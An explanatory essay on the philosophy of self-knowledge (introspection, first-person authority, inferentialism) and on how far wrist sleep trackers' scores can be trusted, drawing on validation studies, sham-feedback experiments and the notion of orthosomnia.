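# Self-Knowledge from Self-Tracking and Conversational AI

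## What it takes to know oneself

Self-knowledge is knowledge of facts about oneself, from present thoughts and feelings to character, habits and bodily states. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean knowledge of what one is feeling, thinking, believing or wanting, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised 2026). The wider sense is closer to what people want from a fitness band. In 2007 Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly founded the Quantified Self, a network of people who record their own sleep, diet, mood or productivity. Its motto is "self-knowledge through numbers". In *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler traces the same ambition from wearable devices to music services that sort listeners into personality types, and then to chatbots that people talk to about their day.

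All of these supply information, but information becomes knowledge only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief rests on something better than luck or misplaced trust. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate trusts her therapist, so she believes him when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. In fact she trusts her mother, so her belief about her own mind is sincere but false. Even if the therapist had been right, one could still ask whether Kate knew the fact or had merely taken his word for it.

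### Thoughts, emotions, traits and the body

Suppose someone says "I'm thinking about tomorrow's meeting", "I'm angry with my brother", "I'm a fussy person" and "my heart is beating ninety times a minute". All four are claims to self-knowledge, but they differ in how easily the speaker could be wrong and in who could correct her.

She needs no evidence to know that she is having the thought about the meeting, and it is hard to see how she could be mistaken. Anger is less simple. Only she can feel it, but it also shows in her face and conduct, and other people sometimes notice it before she does. De Vlieger and Giustina argue in *Introspection of Emotions* that knowing an emotion has to start with attention to how it feels, but that such attention is not enough by itself.

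A character trait is a long-term, stable disposition, so no single moment of attention can reveal it. The evidence is spread over years, and friends and colleagues have much of it. Some philosophers doubt that character traits exist. Gilbert Harman points to Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which 65 percent of the participants were prepared to give a stranger what they took to be a 450-volt shock, and concludes that situations explain behaviour better than character does. *Knowing Yourself*, a chapter of the philosopher Quassim Cassam's book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, replies that an extreme situation may override character, but that a pattern across someone's work, home and bedtime habits is hard to explain without it.

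A person has no special authority about her own heart rate, and a cheap sensor will usually measure it better than she can. Osler notes that trackers often supply facts people could not ordinarily get, either because nobody can keep count (steps) or because they happen in the body unnoticed (heartbeats, eye movements in sleep). Her authority is different when it comes to how rested or tense she feels, because those are mental states even when a device infers them from her pulse.

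Cassam (2015) distinguishes *trivial* self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you have socks on or that you like London better than any other city, from *substantial* self-knowledge, such as knowledge of your character, emotions, values and abilities. In his book he lists ten marks of the substantial kind. Among them are that you can be wrong about it, that there may be obstacles to getting it, that it takes effort and evidence, that other people can challenge it, and that it bears on your picture of yourself. The difference is one of degree. Knowledge of one's emotions is often substantial, but a parent does not normally have to work out that she loves her child. Knowledge of a step count also has only some of the marks. It takes evidence and is easy to get wrong, but it need not affect people's sense of who they are until they start to read it as a measure of fitness or willpower.

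Almost all philosophical work has dealt with the trivial kind, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Self-Knowledge for Humans* notes. Philosophers have focused on it because knowledge of one's own passing thoughts seems unlike any other knowledge. Knowledge of one's character seems less puzzling because it looks like ordinary knowledge from evidence. But people who buy trackers or consult chatbots mostly want the substantial kind.

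### What is special about the first person

People tend to assume that they stand in a special relation to their own minds. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) separates two parts of the assumption. Access to one's own mental states is "privileged" if one's beliefs about them are more likely to amount to knowledge than one's beliefs about other things. It is "peculiar" if one gets those beliefs by a method that other people cannot use. Introspection, in the sense of finding out about one's own current mental states in a way open only to oneself, is such a method. It need not be a good one. Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, compares the possibility to an unreliable witness who will speak only to you. (The thesis of the extended mind, on which some mental states consist partly of things outside the body, such as a notebook, makes trouble for peculiar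 access, since anyone can read a notebook.)

Doyle adds the idea of first-person authority, the presumption that what people sincerely say about their own current mental states is true. This authority belongs to what a person says, and it could hold even if introspection were poor. On a view that philosophers often trace to Wittgenstein, it is largely a social rule. In ordinary circumstances, someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how such talk works.

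Doyle illustrates the strength of the presumption by comparing two remarks. If I tell you that our friend Tom is upset about last night's baseball game, and you know that Tom has no interest in baseball, you may disbelieve me. If I tell you that I want a cup of coffee, and you know that I never drink coffee, that is not enough evidence to disbelieve me. You should take my word unless you also have grounds for an explanation of how I went wrong, for instance that I am drunk, deceiving myself or trying to fit in.

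In *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, Barz (2023) finds this too generous. His counterexample is Ralph, a professor who treats women as less intelligent than men but says he believes the sexes are equally intelligent. Suppose the evidence fits two explanations equally well: Ralph is lying to keep his colleagues' respect, or he is protecting a flattering picture of himself. Then nobody has grounds for choosing either explanation, so Doyle's rule requires everybody to take Ralph at his word, which seems absurd. If Doyle relaxes the rule to require only grounds for thinking there is *some* explanation, it no longer limits when others may reject what a person says about his own beliefs, because every mistake has some cause.

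The objection is a good one against Doyle's exact formula. It leaves standing the ordinary practice of believing people about what they want and feel, and it leaves the limits of that practice where they were. The presumption covers current conscious states. It does not stretch to a person's traits, past or pulse. For the states that it does cover, Doyle and Barz differ on a point that bears directly on any machine that contradicts its user: whether strong contrary evidence is enough, or whether one must also be able to say how the person came to be mistaken. (Whether an AI system could itself have authority about someone's mind is a separate dispute.)

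### Four accounts of how people know their own minds

The oldest account treats introspection as inner observation. John Locke thought the mind's notice of its own workings was enough like perception to be called "internal sense", and in the twentieth century David Armstrong described a self-scanning process that takes mental states as input and produces beliefs about them. For example, when you turn your attention to a toothache, you might find that it throbs and is worse on the left. On this account, such beliefs count as knowledge if the process is reliable, as eyesight is, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Armstrong accepted that a scanner in one person's head could in principle be linked to another person's mental states.

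Sydney Shoemaker objected that if introspection were a kind of sense, a fully rational person could lack it, as a person can lack sight. Such a "self-blind" person would watch herself reach for the aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. Shoemaker thought such a person could not exist. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational creature knows its own mind, it could still do so through inner observation.

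In 1982, Gareth Evans pointed out that people often answer questions about their minds without looking inward. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider armies, alliances and governments, just as you would if they asked whether there will be one. In what philosophers call the transparency method, you learn whether you believe something by asking whether it is true.

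Alex Byrne has turned the method into a rule of inference, which runs from the premise *p* to the conclusion *I believe that p*. Anyone who follows the rule reaches a true conclusion, even if *p* is false, because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. Otherwise the inference would be a bad one, since many things are true that I do not believe. The rule works only for one's own beliefs, because the fact that it is snowing is poor evidence that someone else believes it is. The main difficulty is that thinking about geopolitics, for example, may produce a new opinion about war and leave it unclear what you believed before anyone asked. The method also provides little substantial self-knowledge, since a man cannot learn whether he is fussy, for instance, by studying the outside world.

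Inferentialism is the view that people know much of their own minds the way they know other minds, by inference from evidence. Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that knowing oneself differs from knowing others at most in degree. In his view, the difference is only that each person is always present to observe what he does and can "eavesdrop" on his own silent monologue. Peter Carruthers has proposed that a single mind-reading system, which evolved to understand other people, also interprets the thinker's own feelings, inner speech and circumstances.

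Krista Lawlor gives an example of a woman inferring what she wants. Katherine is standing by her son's crib when she catches herself thinking "have another". She can't tell from the words alone whether she wants a second child or is only daydreaming. So she imagines a newborn in her arms, notices that the thought makes her happy, and concludes that she does want another child.

Cassam extends the account to character with an invented man called Woody, who files and labels everything at work and argues with his teenage children about the state of their rooms. Woody notices that he feels dismay when he pictures those rooms and an urge to go back and clear his desk. From these "internal promptings" he infers that he cares about order, and from that, together with some idea of what fastidiousness is, that he is fastidious. His friends can reach the same conclusion, but only from what he does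 and says. On Cassam's view, Woody differs from them only in having evidence they lack, which he still has to interpret.

Love is a harder case for the account. In Proust's novel, Marcel examines his feelings, concludes that he no longer loves Albertine, and then hears that she has left. His anguish shows him that he was wrong. Martha Nussbaum holds that the suffering is itself the knowledge, and that Marcel did not love Albertine while he was denying it. Cassam replies that people also suffer when someone they merely depend on leaves, so the anguish is evidence, which Marcel must interpret correctly. Cassam's view seems better, because people plainly do mistake dependence for love, and they couldn't if the suffering were itself knowledge of love. But the example also gives reason to doubt that people can learn about their feelings by calmly analyzing a record. Marcel's analysis led him to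 the wrong conclusion, and he recognized his mistake when Albertine's departure made him feel something.

Agentialists object to all the accounts that treat the thinker as an observer. They hold that, in central cases, people know their own beliefs and intentions by making up their minds. When a friend asks whether you are going to apply for a job, you weigh the pay against the commute and decide. You know what you intend because you have just decided it, not because you searched yourself for symptoms of an intention. Richard Moran, the best-known agentialist, accepts Evans's method but justifies it differently. He argues that rational thought would be impossible unless people had the right to assume that their attitudes follow their reasons. Given that right, a person may answer "do you believe it?" by considering the reasons for believing it. Andreotta (2022), in *More than Just a Passing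 Cognitive Show*, argues that someone who knew her beliefs and intentions only by observation would be estranged from them, as if she were watching a film of her inner life.

Agentialists need to explain why control over a fact should yield knowledge of it, since knowledge normally depends on the fact known. My belief about where the dog is, for example, should depend on where the dog is. The usual agentialist account is also narrow, because nobody decides to have a headache. Victoria McGeer offers a broader version. She argues that a person who says "I want to go to the beach" takes on a commitment to act accordingly, and that people can predict themselves well partly because they have the power to make their predictions come true.

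The four accounts conflict less than they appear to, because each suits a different kind of self-knowledge. Inner observation suits aches and sensations, transparency suits beliefs, agentialism suits decisions, and inference suits traits, values and the harder emotions. Some philosophers now defend roughly this kind of pluralism, although Byrne, for one, tries to explain all self-knowledge with a single method. If the pluralists are right, information from a device can contribute to some kinds of self-knowledge much more easily than to others. Woody can use it as one more piece of evidence, but anyone deciding whether to take the job still has to make that decision themselves.

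### How people misjudge themselves

The best-known evidence against people's knowledge of their own minds comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one study, they set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked about it directly. A companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the right-hand end.

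Other experiments in the paper had the same outcome. The researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, yet hardly any gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

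Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this position explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they reached it. They then report the answer as if they had observed it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had swayed them. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a person's ratings.

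The participants' reports closely matched the observers' guesses, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both groups were right about how intelligent the applicant seemed, as the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects and the observers' guesses 0.98. The participants' accuracy was close to nil for how much they liked her (−0.31), how sympathetic she seemed (0.14) and how flexible she seemed (0.11), and the observers did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson therefore set a strict standard, under which a correct report shows awareness of one's own mental processes only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

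These results need careful interpretation. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted that their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. They also allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the factor under study was often only one cause among several. In 2002, Wilson conceded that the argument fails where the conscious self causes the response. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, which is different from introspecting the deciding itself. That seems right, since no shopper was wrong about which pair she preferred. The evidence bears on answers to "why did I do that?", the sort of question people take to therapists and, lately, to chatbots.

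In the same paper, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell describe having students write essays against their own opinions, in conditions that usually lead people to shift towards what they have written. The students' opinions shifted, and when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. Members of a control group, whose opinions had not shifted, remembered correctly.

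In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make large mistakes even about their current experience, and even after calm and careful reflection. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely introspects and finds no anger, but he judges that she reads his face better than he introspects.

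Readers can test Schwitzgebel's case about vision themselves. Most people think they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment. But if they fix their eyes on a point, hold a playing card they haven't looked at off to one side at arm's length, and move it slowly towards the centre, most are astonished at how close it must come before they can name it. Sharp vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at that distance. The test shows that people misjudge what they can see. Schwitzgebel thinks they also misjudge their visual experience, because they check whether part of the scene is clear by glancing at it, which makes it clear.

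Schwitzgebel's other main evidence is disagreement. At a seminar in 2002, after a week's discussion of the experience of thinking, 17 participants held that thought has a distinctive feel beyond images and inner speech, and eight disagreed. Unless people with similar brains and behaviour have enormously different inner lives, one side was wrong about something present to them all week. Both sides may have reported correctly what they found if introspection changes the experience, but Schwitzgebel replies that introspection would then reveal little about experience when nobody is introspecting. He suspects that people feel so sure about their own experience because no one ever shows them that they were wrong.

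He grants that it is hard to go far wrong about a severe pain or a bright red patch straight ahead, and that "I'm thinking" is true whenever anyone thinks it. His evidence is informal, drawn from conversations, exercises and a show of hands, and it doesn't provide an error rate. It is strongest on questions people seldom ask, such as whether joy has a location in the body, and it doesn't generally justify overruling someone who says her tooth hurts.

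The case of the dishes raises a deeper problem. Schwitzgebel accepts that his wife was right, but it is unclear what would show that she was. Alvin Goldman called this the problem of calibration. Researchers can treat a brain scan as a sign of pain only because they first matched scans with what people said they felt. Where introspection is the original source of evidence, there may be no outside check that does not already rely on it.

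### Facts, interpretations and stories

A person may learn a correct and well-founded fact about themselves and still not know most of what they wanted to know. Osler uses *self-knowledge* to mean broadly factual information about oneself. She distinguishes it from *self-understanding*, which is a person's interpretation of what such facts mean and why they hold, and from a *self-narrative*, which is the story someone tells about who they have been, are and are becoming. "I walked 3,000 steps a day this month" is self-knowledge, if it is true. "I walk less because I've been low since the move" is an interpretation. "I used to be an active person and I'm finding my way back" is part of a self-narrative.

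Facts, interpretations and stories about oneself depend on one another. A person's story draws on facts and interpretations, and it also affects what she notices. Someone who thinks of herself as formerly active will notice the step count and overlook the evenings she spent with new friends. Osler leaves open whether there is any substantial "self" that the story is about.

Different kinds of self-knowledge are open to different mistakes. A count can be wrong. People can also explain a correct count wrongly, and Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that they easily find a plausible wrong explanation. A story can mislead by leaving things out, even if everything in it is true. There may be more than one fair way to tell a life, but Osler insists that something has gone wrong when a cruel person sees himself as self-sacrificing.

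### Questions to ask of a reading

When a device, an algorithm or a chatbot makes a statement about a person, it helps to establish first what kind of fact the statement is about. Labels can make this unclear. For example, "recovery" on a screen might refer to the state of the heart or to a feeling of being rested, and the wearer has authority only about the feeling. A statement may also move from fact to interpretation in one sentence, as in "you slept badly because you are anxious".

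Checking a reading also requires a criterion, an independent standard to compare it with. Steps have a good one, since somebody can film the walk and count them. For traits, researchers have to rely on questionnaires or on the judgments of people who know the person, and either can be wrong. For feelings, the usual criterion is the person's own report, so it is hard to claim that a device's reading proves the person mistaken. A life story may have no single criterion, although particular claims within it do.

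Once there is a criterion to check a reading against, the reading can be tested for accuracy and consistency. Bathroom scales that always show two kilograms too much are consistent but inaccurate. A system that gives different answers on the same data must be wrong at least some of the time, however convincing each answer sounds. A system can also be accurate on average over a large group and still make large errors about a particular member. Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness suggests checking whether a statement fits the person any better than a guess from a general description of people in the same situation.

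A person can believe an accurate reading without having a good reason to. Externalist philosophers hold that a belief from a reliable source can be knowledge even if the believer does not know the source is reliable. Internalists require reasons that the believer could give. On either view, Kate's claim to self-knowledge is weak if she would have believed her therapist whatever he said. Feeling that one has gained an insight is not a good reason to believe it. Osler, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, argues that tidy numbers can make people feel they have understood, which tempts them to stop asking questions.

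Finally, hearing a statement about oneself may change whether it is true. Charles Taylor's example is remorse, which includes a sense of having done wrong. Someone who thinks it over and decides that the act was not wrong may find that the remorse has gone. Trackers also affect behaviour, and many people buy them for that purpose. A *self-fulfilling reading* is one that changes the person so that they come to fit it. Suppose that in January an app describes a woman as a morning person, and she starts getting up at six because of it. By March the description is true, but that is no evidence that it was true in January. Checking that would require a record of her habits from before she read it.

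## A sleep tracker that contradicts the sleeper

Sleep is an obvious thing for members of the Quantified Self network to measure, because people can't watch themselves sleeping. In the morning, they estimate how long they slept from when they turned off the light, when they last saw the clock and how they feel. Gary Wolf, the network's co-founder, wrote in 2010 that people without data "steer by guesswork", and he was right about the length of a night's sleep.

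Suppose a woman wakes up feeling rested, but her watch shows a sleep score of 58 out of 100 and less than six hours of sleep. If she thought she had slept for seven and a half, her estimate conflicts with the watch's reading on a bodily fact about which she has no special authority. If she claims only that she feels rested, there is no conflict yet, since people can feel rested after a short night. The score makes the two claims hard to keep apart because a low score is easily read as "a bad night", which can mean either too few hours of sleep or a night that left her tired.

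### From movement and pulse to a score

A typical wrist tracker has two main sensors. An accelerometer registers movement, and an optical sensor shines light into the skin to detect the small changes in blood volume with each heartbeat. According to *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* (2026), the device sends the raw signals to a phone app, which uploads them to a server, where the manufacturer's algorithm converts them into sleep measures. People move less when they fall asleep, even less in deep sleep, and mostly not at all in REM sleep, the stage of rapid eye movements and vivid dreams. Their pulse also slows, and the intervals between beats become more variable. The algorithm uses these patterns to label each stretch of the night as waking, light sleep, deep sleep or REM sleep.

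Sleep researchers identify these stages mainly from brain activity, which a watch does not record. Its algorithm has to infer them from movement and heart rate, and someone lying awake but still, with a slow pulse, looks much like a sleeper. Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, note that movement sensors can count quiet reading in bed as sleep and restless sleep as waking. They also say that manufacturers disclose too little about their algorithms for anyone to understand their strengths and weaknesses.

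Fitbit's sleep score combines duration, quality and "restoration" into a total of up to 100, according to *Effects of a Valerian‐Hops Extract Combination (Ze 91019) on Sleep Duration*, a trial of a herbal sleep remedy that used the score as a measure. Fitbit has to decide how much each part counts. A laboratory can check some of the parts, such as minutes asleep, but no independent measurement exists to check the total against.

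### Checking a tracker in the laboratory

Researchers check a tracker's measurements of those ingredients against polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone. A technician labels each 30-second stretch of the recording, called an epoch, according to published rules, and researchers compare the tracker's labels with the technician's. *Sensitivity* is the percentage of sleep epochs that the tracker labels as sleep, and *specificity* is the percentage of waking epochs that it labels as waking. The technician's labels depend on human judgment, and technicians sometimes differ, so Schyvens and colleagues had one technician do all the scoring.

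Schyvens and colleagues tested six models of sleep tracker on 62 adults, 52 of them men and some with suspected sleep apnoea, who each wore two to four trackers for a night at Antwerp University Hospital. All six models labelled more than 90 percent of sleep epochs correctly, but they were much worse at detecting waking. The best, the Apple Watch Series 8, correctly labelled an average of 52 percent of waking epochs, and the worst, the Garmin Vivosmart 4, 29 percent. The Garmin recorded an average of four minutes awake after its wearers first fell asleep, compared with 42 minutes in the laboratory recordings.

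A bracelet that labelled every epoch as sleep would have 100 percent sensitivity, and on a good night most of its labels would be right. Researchers therefore also calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The six trackers scored between 0.21 and 0.53.

The Fitbit Sense overestimated total sleep by only six minutes on average, but 95 percent of its errors should fall between an underestimate of 125 minutes and an overestimate of 137. For the Apple Watch, the range was from 38 minutes too little to 78 too much. A wearer can't tell from the average error how far off her own reading is.

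Sleep stages are even harder for trackers to measure. *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (2024) found that an Oura ring, a Fitbit and an Apple Watch all came close to laboratory measurements of total sleep, but the Apple Watch underestimated deep sleep by 43 minutes. In Antwerp, the Whoop band overestimated it, recording an average of 92 minutes against the laboratory's 61. A low deep-sleep reading may therefore be the device's error rather than a lack of deep sleep.

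Some newer systems do better. *Beyond the Hype?* (2026) compared eight trackers with polysomnography in the homes of 18 people over five nights. The share of epochs assigned the correct sleep stage ranged from 56 percent for a ring called Circul+ to 84 percent for software that uses a heart-rate band on the arm or chest. The Oura ring and a later Apple Watch were both at about 72 percent.

### Why poor sleepers get the worst readings

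Errors about waking matter little to people who sleep soundly, because they spend little of the night awake. For people who sleep badly, the same error rate produces a much larger mistake. If a person sleeps for *S* minutes and lies awake for *W*, and the tracker has sensitivity *a* and specificity *b*, then it will show about

*aS* + (1 − *b*)*W*

minutes of sleep. The first term is the sleep that it labels correctly, and the second is the waking time that it mistakes for sleep.

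Two people might each spend eight hours in bed, one sleeping for 420 minutes and lying awake for 60, the other sleeping for 300 and lying awake for 180. The Apple Watch's average rates from Antwerp were 96.27 percent for detecting sleep and 52.15 percent for detecting waking. At those rates, it would record 433 minutes of sleep for the good sleeper (404 of real sleep plus 29 of waking) and 375 for the poor sleeper (289 plus 86). The first total is 13 minutes too high and the second is 75 minutes too high. The difference between the two errors would be larger with the Garmin's rates (95.92 and 29.39 percent).

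| Source of the figure | Good sleeper (minutes asleep) | Poor sleeper (minutes asleep) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sleep | 420 | 300 | 120 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 433 | 375 | 58 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 445 | 415 | 30 |

The Garmin would show almost seven hours' sleep for someone who lay awake for three hours. It would show a real two-hour difference between the two sleepers as only half an hour. If the poor sleeper says she was awake half the night, the reading is weak evidence against her. *The untapped potential of ballistographic technology in behavioural sleep medicine* (2026) makes the same point about movement monitors in the treatment of insomnia, since patients may lie still for long periods while trying to fall asleep.

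The calculation assumes that a tracker's error rates stay the same from person to person and night to night, but the specificity of both models varied widely between wearers. Schyvens and colleagues saw no clear pattern linking the size of the error to the length of sleep, whereas other comparisons found worse readings on bad nights. In *Beyond the Hype?*, errors grew drastically on fragmented, shortened or extended nights, and *Selecting a sleep tracker* traced the bias to nights when people took a long time to fall asleep or lay awake later. *Beyond the Hype?* had few participants, but its researchers deliberately shortened and lengthened participants' sleep, which makes it a more direct test than recording one ordinary night per person.

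Wearing a tracker for longer makes its measures more reliable, but a bias towards recording sleep does not average out over more nights. Ravindran, Della Monica and colleagues (2026), in *Are different consumer sleep technologies measuring the same essential aspects of sleep?*, followed 74 older adults, 20 of them with dementia, for 752 nights in total. Each participant used a watch, a sensor under the mattress, a research-grade movement monitor and a sleep diary. On single nights, most measures from one device correlated only weakly with the same measures from another, and only duration showed a consistent, moderate correlation between devices. Within a week, 71 percent of the measures became acceptably reliable for distinguishing one participant from another.

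Sleepers also misjudge their own sleep. The British Psychological Society describes a study from about 2004 in which people with insomnia worried less about sleep after a movement monitor showed them falling asleep faster than they had thought. The monitor may have corrected a false belief, but a monitor that records lying still as sleep would show this even if the patients' own estimates had been right. It is therefore hard to tell from this evidence alone how much of their relief came from accurate information.

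### When a false reading changes the day

A wrong reading can also affect how people feel and perform. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) first asked 50 students how deeply they had slept. The students then learned in a short lesson that adults normally spend 20 to 25 percent of their sleep in REM, and that people who get less do worse on tests of learning and memory, while people who get more do better. The experimenter attached electrodes and falsely claimed that a new technique could measure last night's REM percentage from traces in the body the next day. The experimenter then told a randomly chosen half of the students that they had spent 16.2 percent of the night in REM, told the other half 28.7 percent, and added that people are poor judges of their own sleep.

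The students then took a demanding arithmetic test. They heard a number every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the number before it. Those who believed they had slept badly got an average of 22 out of 50 right, and those who believed they had slept well got 35. Before the false reading, the students had their own impressions of how deeply they had slept, but these made no difference to their scores.

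The experimenter knew which reading each student had received and might have treated the two groups differently. In a second experiment, with 114 students, the tests were given by another experimenter who did not know the hypotheses. The gap in arithmetic shrank by about half, with the supposed good sleepers scoring 32 and the supposed poor sleepers 26. The supposed good sleepers also produced more words beginning with given letters, 51 against 44. The groups did not differ reliably at matching symbols to numbers or repeating strings of digits. The researchers had expected this for the digit test, which sleep loss seldom affects, but not for the symbol test.

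On the word test, however, students who received the bad reading produced more words if they had felt well rested. Draganich and Erdal suggest that people may find it easier to resist bad news when they can see that they are succeeding at a task.

The researchers argue that their control groups rule out the possibility that students simply behaved as the experiment seemed to require. This is not convincing, because students in those groups answered a question about their sleep and took the tests but received no lesson about REM and no false reading. A student who has just learned that poor sleepers do badly at arithmetic, and that she is one, may give up sooner even if her mental capacity hasn't changed. Still, the cause would matter less than the lower mark to someone with an exam that morning.

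*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment, closer to ordinary use, in which 63 people with insomnia received a watch that displayed false feedback about their sleep when they got up. By evening, those shown a bad result rated their alertness 0.79 standard deviations lower than those shown a good one, and their sleepiness and fatigue 0.55 higher. On a computerised vigilance test, which measured how quickly they reacted, the groups differed by only 0.12, too little to distinguish from chance. Everyone received either good or bad feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the bad feedback did harm, the good feedback helped, or both.

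In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) tested whether a false sleep score affects sleep itself. They asked healthy sleepers to keep a diary for a week, then emailed them a false score of either 92 out of 100, with a smiling face, or 22, with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the two groups did not differ in how agitated they felt before bed or how well they reported sleeping over the next week. Robson and colleagues measured the nights that followed rather than performance during the day, so this is not a failed replication of Draganich and Erdal. It does count against the idea that one bad score can ruin a healthy person's sleep. But people use trackers daily, and the study did not test whether a bad score every morning for a year would have that effect.

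These experiments complicate testing a tracker at home by checking whether bad readings go with bad days. A wearer who sees a score of 58 at breakfast and feels sluggish by noon may conclude that the watch was right, but the score itself may have helped make her sluggish, even if she slept well. A better test would be to write down how rested she feels each morning before she looks at the score, then compare the two after a few weeks. Gavriloff and colleagues took the same precaution by collecting the first symptom reports just before the feedback appeared.

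### Orthosomnia

Some people worry so much about their readings that the worry seems to disturb their sleep. In 2017, Baron and colleagues named this *orthosomnia*, from the Greek for "correct" and the Latin for "sleep", and presented three case reports. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three patients as preoccupied with tracking their sleep and unrested during the day.

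*Orthosomnia* (Pham, 2026) explains how the preoccupation could sustain itself. People fall asleep partly because they stop monitoring and controlling themselves. If a bad score makes someone watch her sleep more closely and try harder to improve it, she becomes more alert at bedtime, sleeps worse and gets another bad score. She may also stay in bed longer to make up for lost sleep. In Pham's account, the harm comes less from measuring sleep than from feeling obliged to act on every measurement, and even a fairly accurate tracker can cause it.

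Pham stresses that orthosomnia is not an established disorder, and there is little evidence that trackers cause it. Three cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how often. People who scored higher on Guldbrandsen and colleagues' scale also tended to be perfectionists and to worry about their health, so some of them might have worried about sleep without a tracker. *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time* (2023) found that marathon runners who used sleep trackers were less satisfied with their sleep. It suggests that anxiety about sleep, inaccurate feedback or both could be responsible, but people who are unhappy with their sleep may also be more likely to buy trackers. *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* (2025), a Canadian survey, cites other studies that link trackers with better sleep.

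Pham advises clinicians to ask whether a patient still uses the data as information or has started to let them determine what she does. For some patients, he recommends a break from nightly scores and more attention to how they function during the day. This advice seems reasonable even if the diagnosis turns out not to be useful, since patients usually care about sleep because it affects how they function during the day.

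### Clarity without understanding

Nguyen's argument about tidy numbers in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) offers an explanation for why someone who feels well would believe a poor sleep score. Osler applies the argument to self-tracking. The pleasant "a-ha" feeling that often comes with understanding makes people more confident and more willing to stop inquiring. But it can occur without understanding, and Nguyen thinks that systems of measurement are good at producing it. A score of 58 looks like the answer to "how did I sleep?", but the user can't tell from it that the algorithm may have missed an hour of waking, or that someone had to choose how to weigh duration against the other components.

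Verbal self-descriptions can produce false clarity too. Someone who thinks "I've always been a bad sleeper" can stop inquiring as readily as someone who sees a score, and a record of bedtimes might lead them to look again. People can also keep questioning a number, since the published error rates let them work out how far to trust a reading. Nguyen's argument applies best to a single composite score without a margin of error, which many trackers show on the first screen.

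Nguyen also argues that measurement can change what people value. Osler gives the example of a learner who starts a language course to speak French and ends up wanting praise from the app's cartoon bird for meeting a daily target. Similarly, someone may start tracking their sleep because they want to feel well and end up wanting a high score. The change is easy to miss because feeling well and scoring high usually go together. It becomes noticeable when they conflict, such as when a man leaves a friend's party early, although he isn't tired, to protect a run of good sleep scores.

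Osler worries about what trackers leave out. Manufacturers choose what to record partly based on what sensors can detect and what users can easily enter. Steps are easy to count, so they come to stand for fitness. Osler fears that people who get used to learning about themselves from data will pay less attention to qualities that are hard to count, such as patience, kindness and bravery. She also worries that a government that urges citizens to count steps and calories may draw attention away from the effects of poverty on health. A sleep score likewise presents the night as the sleeper's own achievement, though a bad score may be due to a night shift, a damp flat or a baby.

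One self-tracker's account supports this. In 2010, Alexandra Carmichael quit after taking 40 measurements a day for a year and a half. She wrote that she had stopped trusting herself, and that a skipped run had come to mean she was lazy. But one person's account can't establish that crowding out happens to people in general. Tracking might equally prompt someone to think about parts of her life that no sensor records. Osler doesn't reject tracking, and says a framework of numbers may sometimes be an advantage.

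### What a log can show

Tracking is most useful when the important fact is a pattern too long or too scattered to remember. Osler's example is endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Doctors often fail to diagnose it. Some women have recorded their symptoms in apps, and the records helped them and their doctors reach a diagnosis. Osler adds that such a record can dispel a woman's own doubts and give her evidence to show other people.

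A symptom log, unlike a sleep tracker, doesn't compete with the user's authority about her current states, because each entry is her own report of pain or tiredness. She cannot feel in one moment that the pain has returned at the same point in each of the last seven months, but the log stores her reports so that someone can compare them and see the pattern. Interpreting that pattern as endometriosis requires medical knowledge that the log doesn't provide, and a doctor can test the interpretation by other means.

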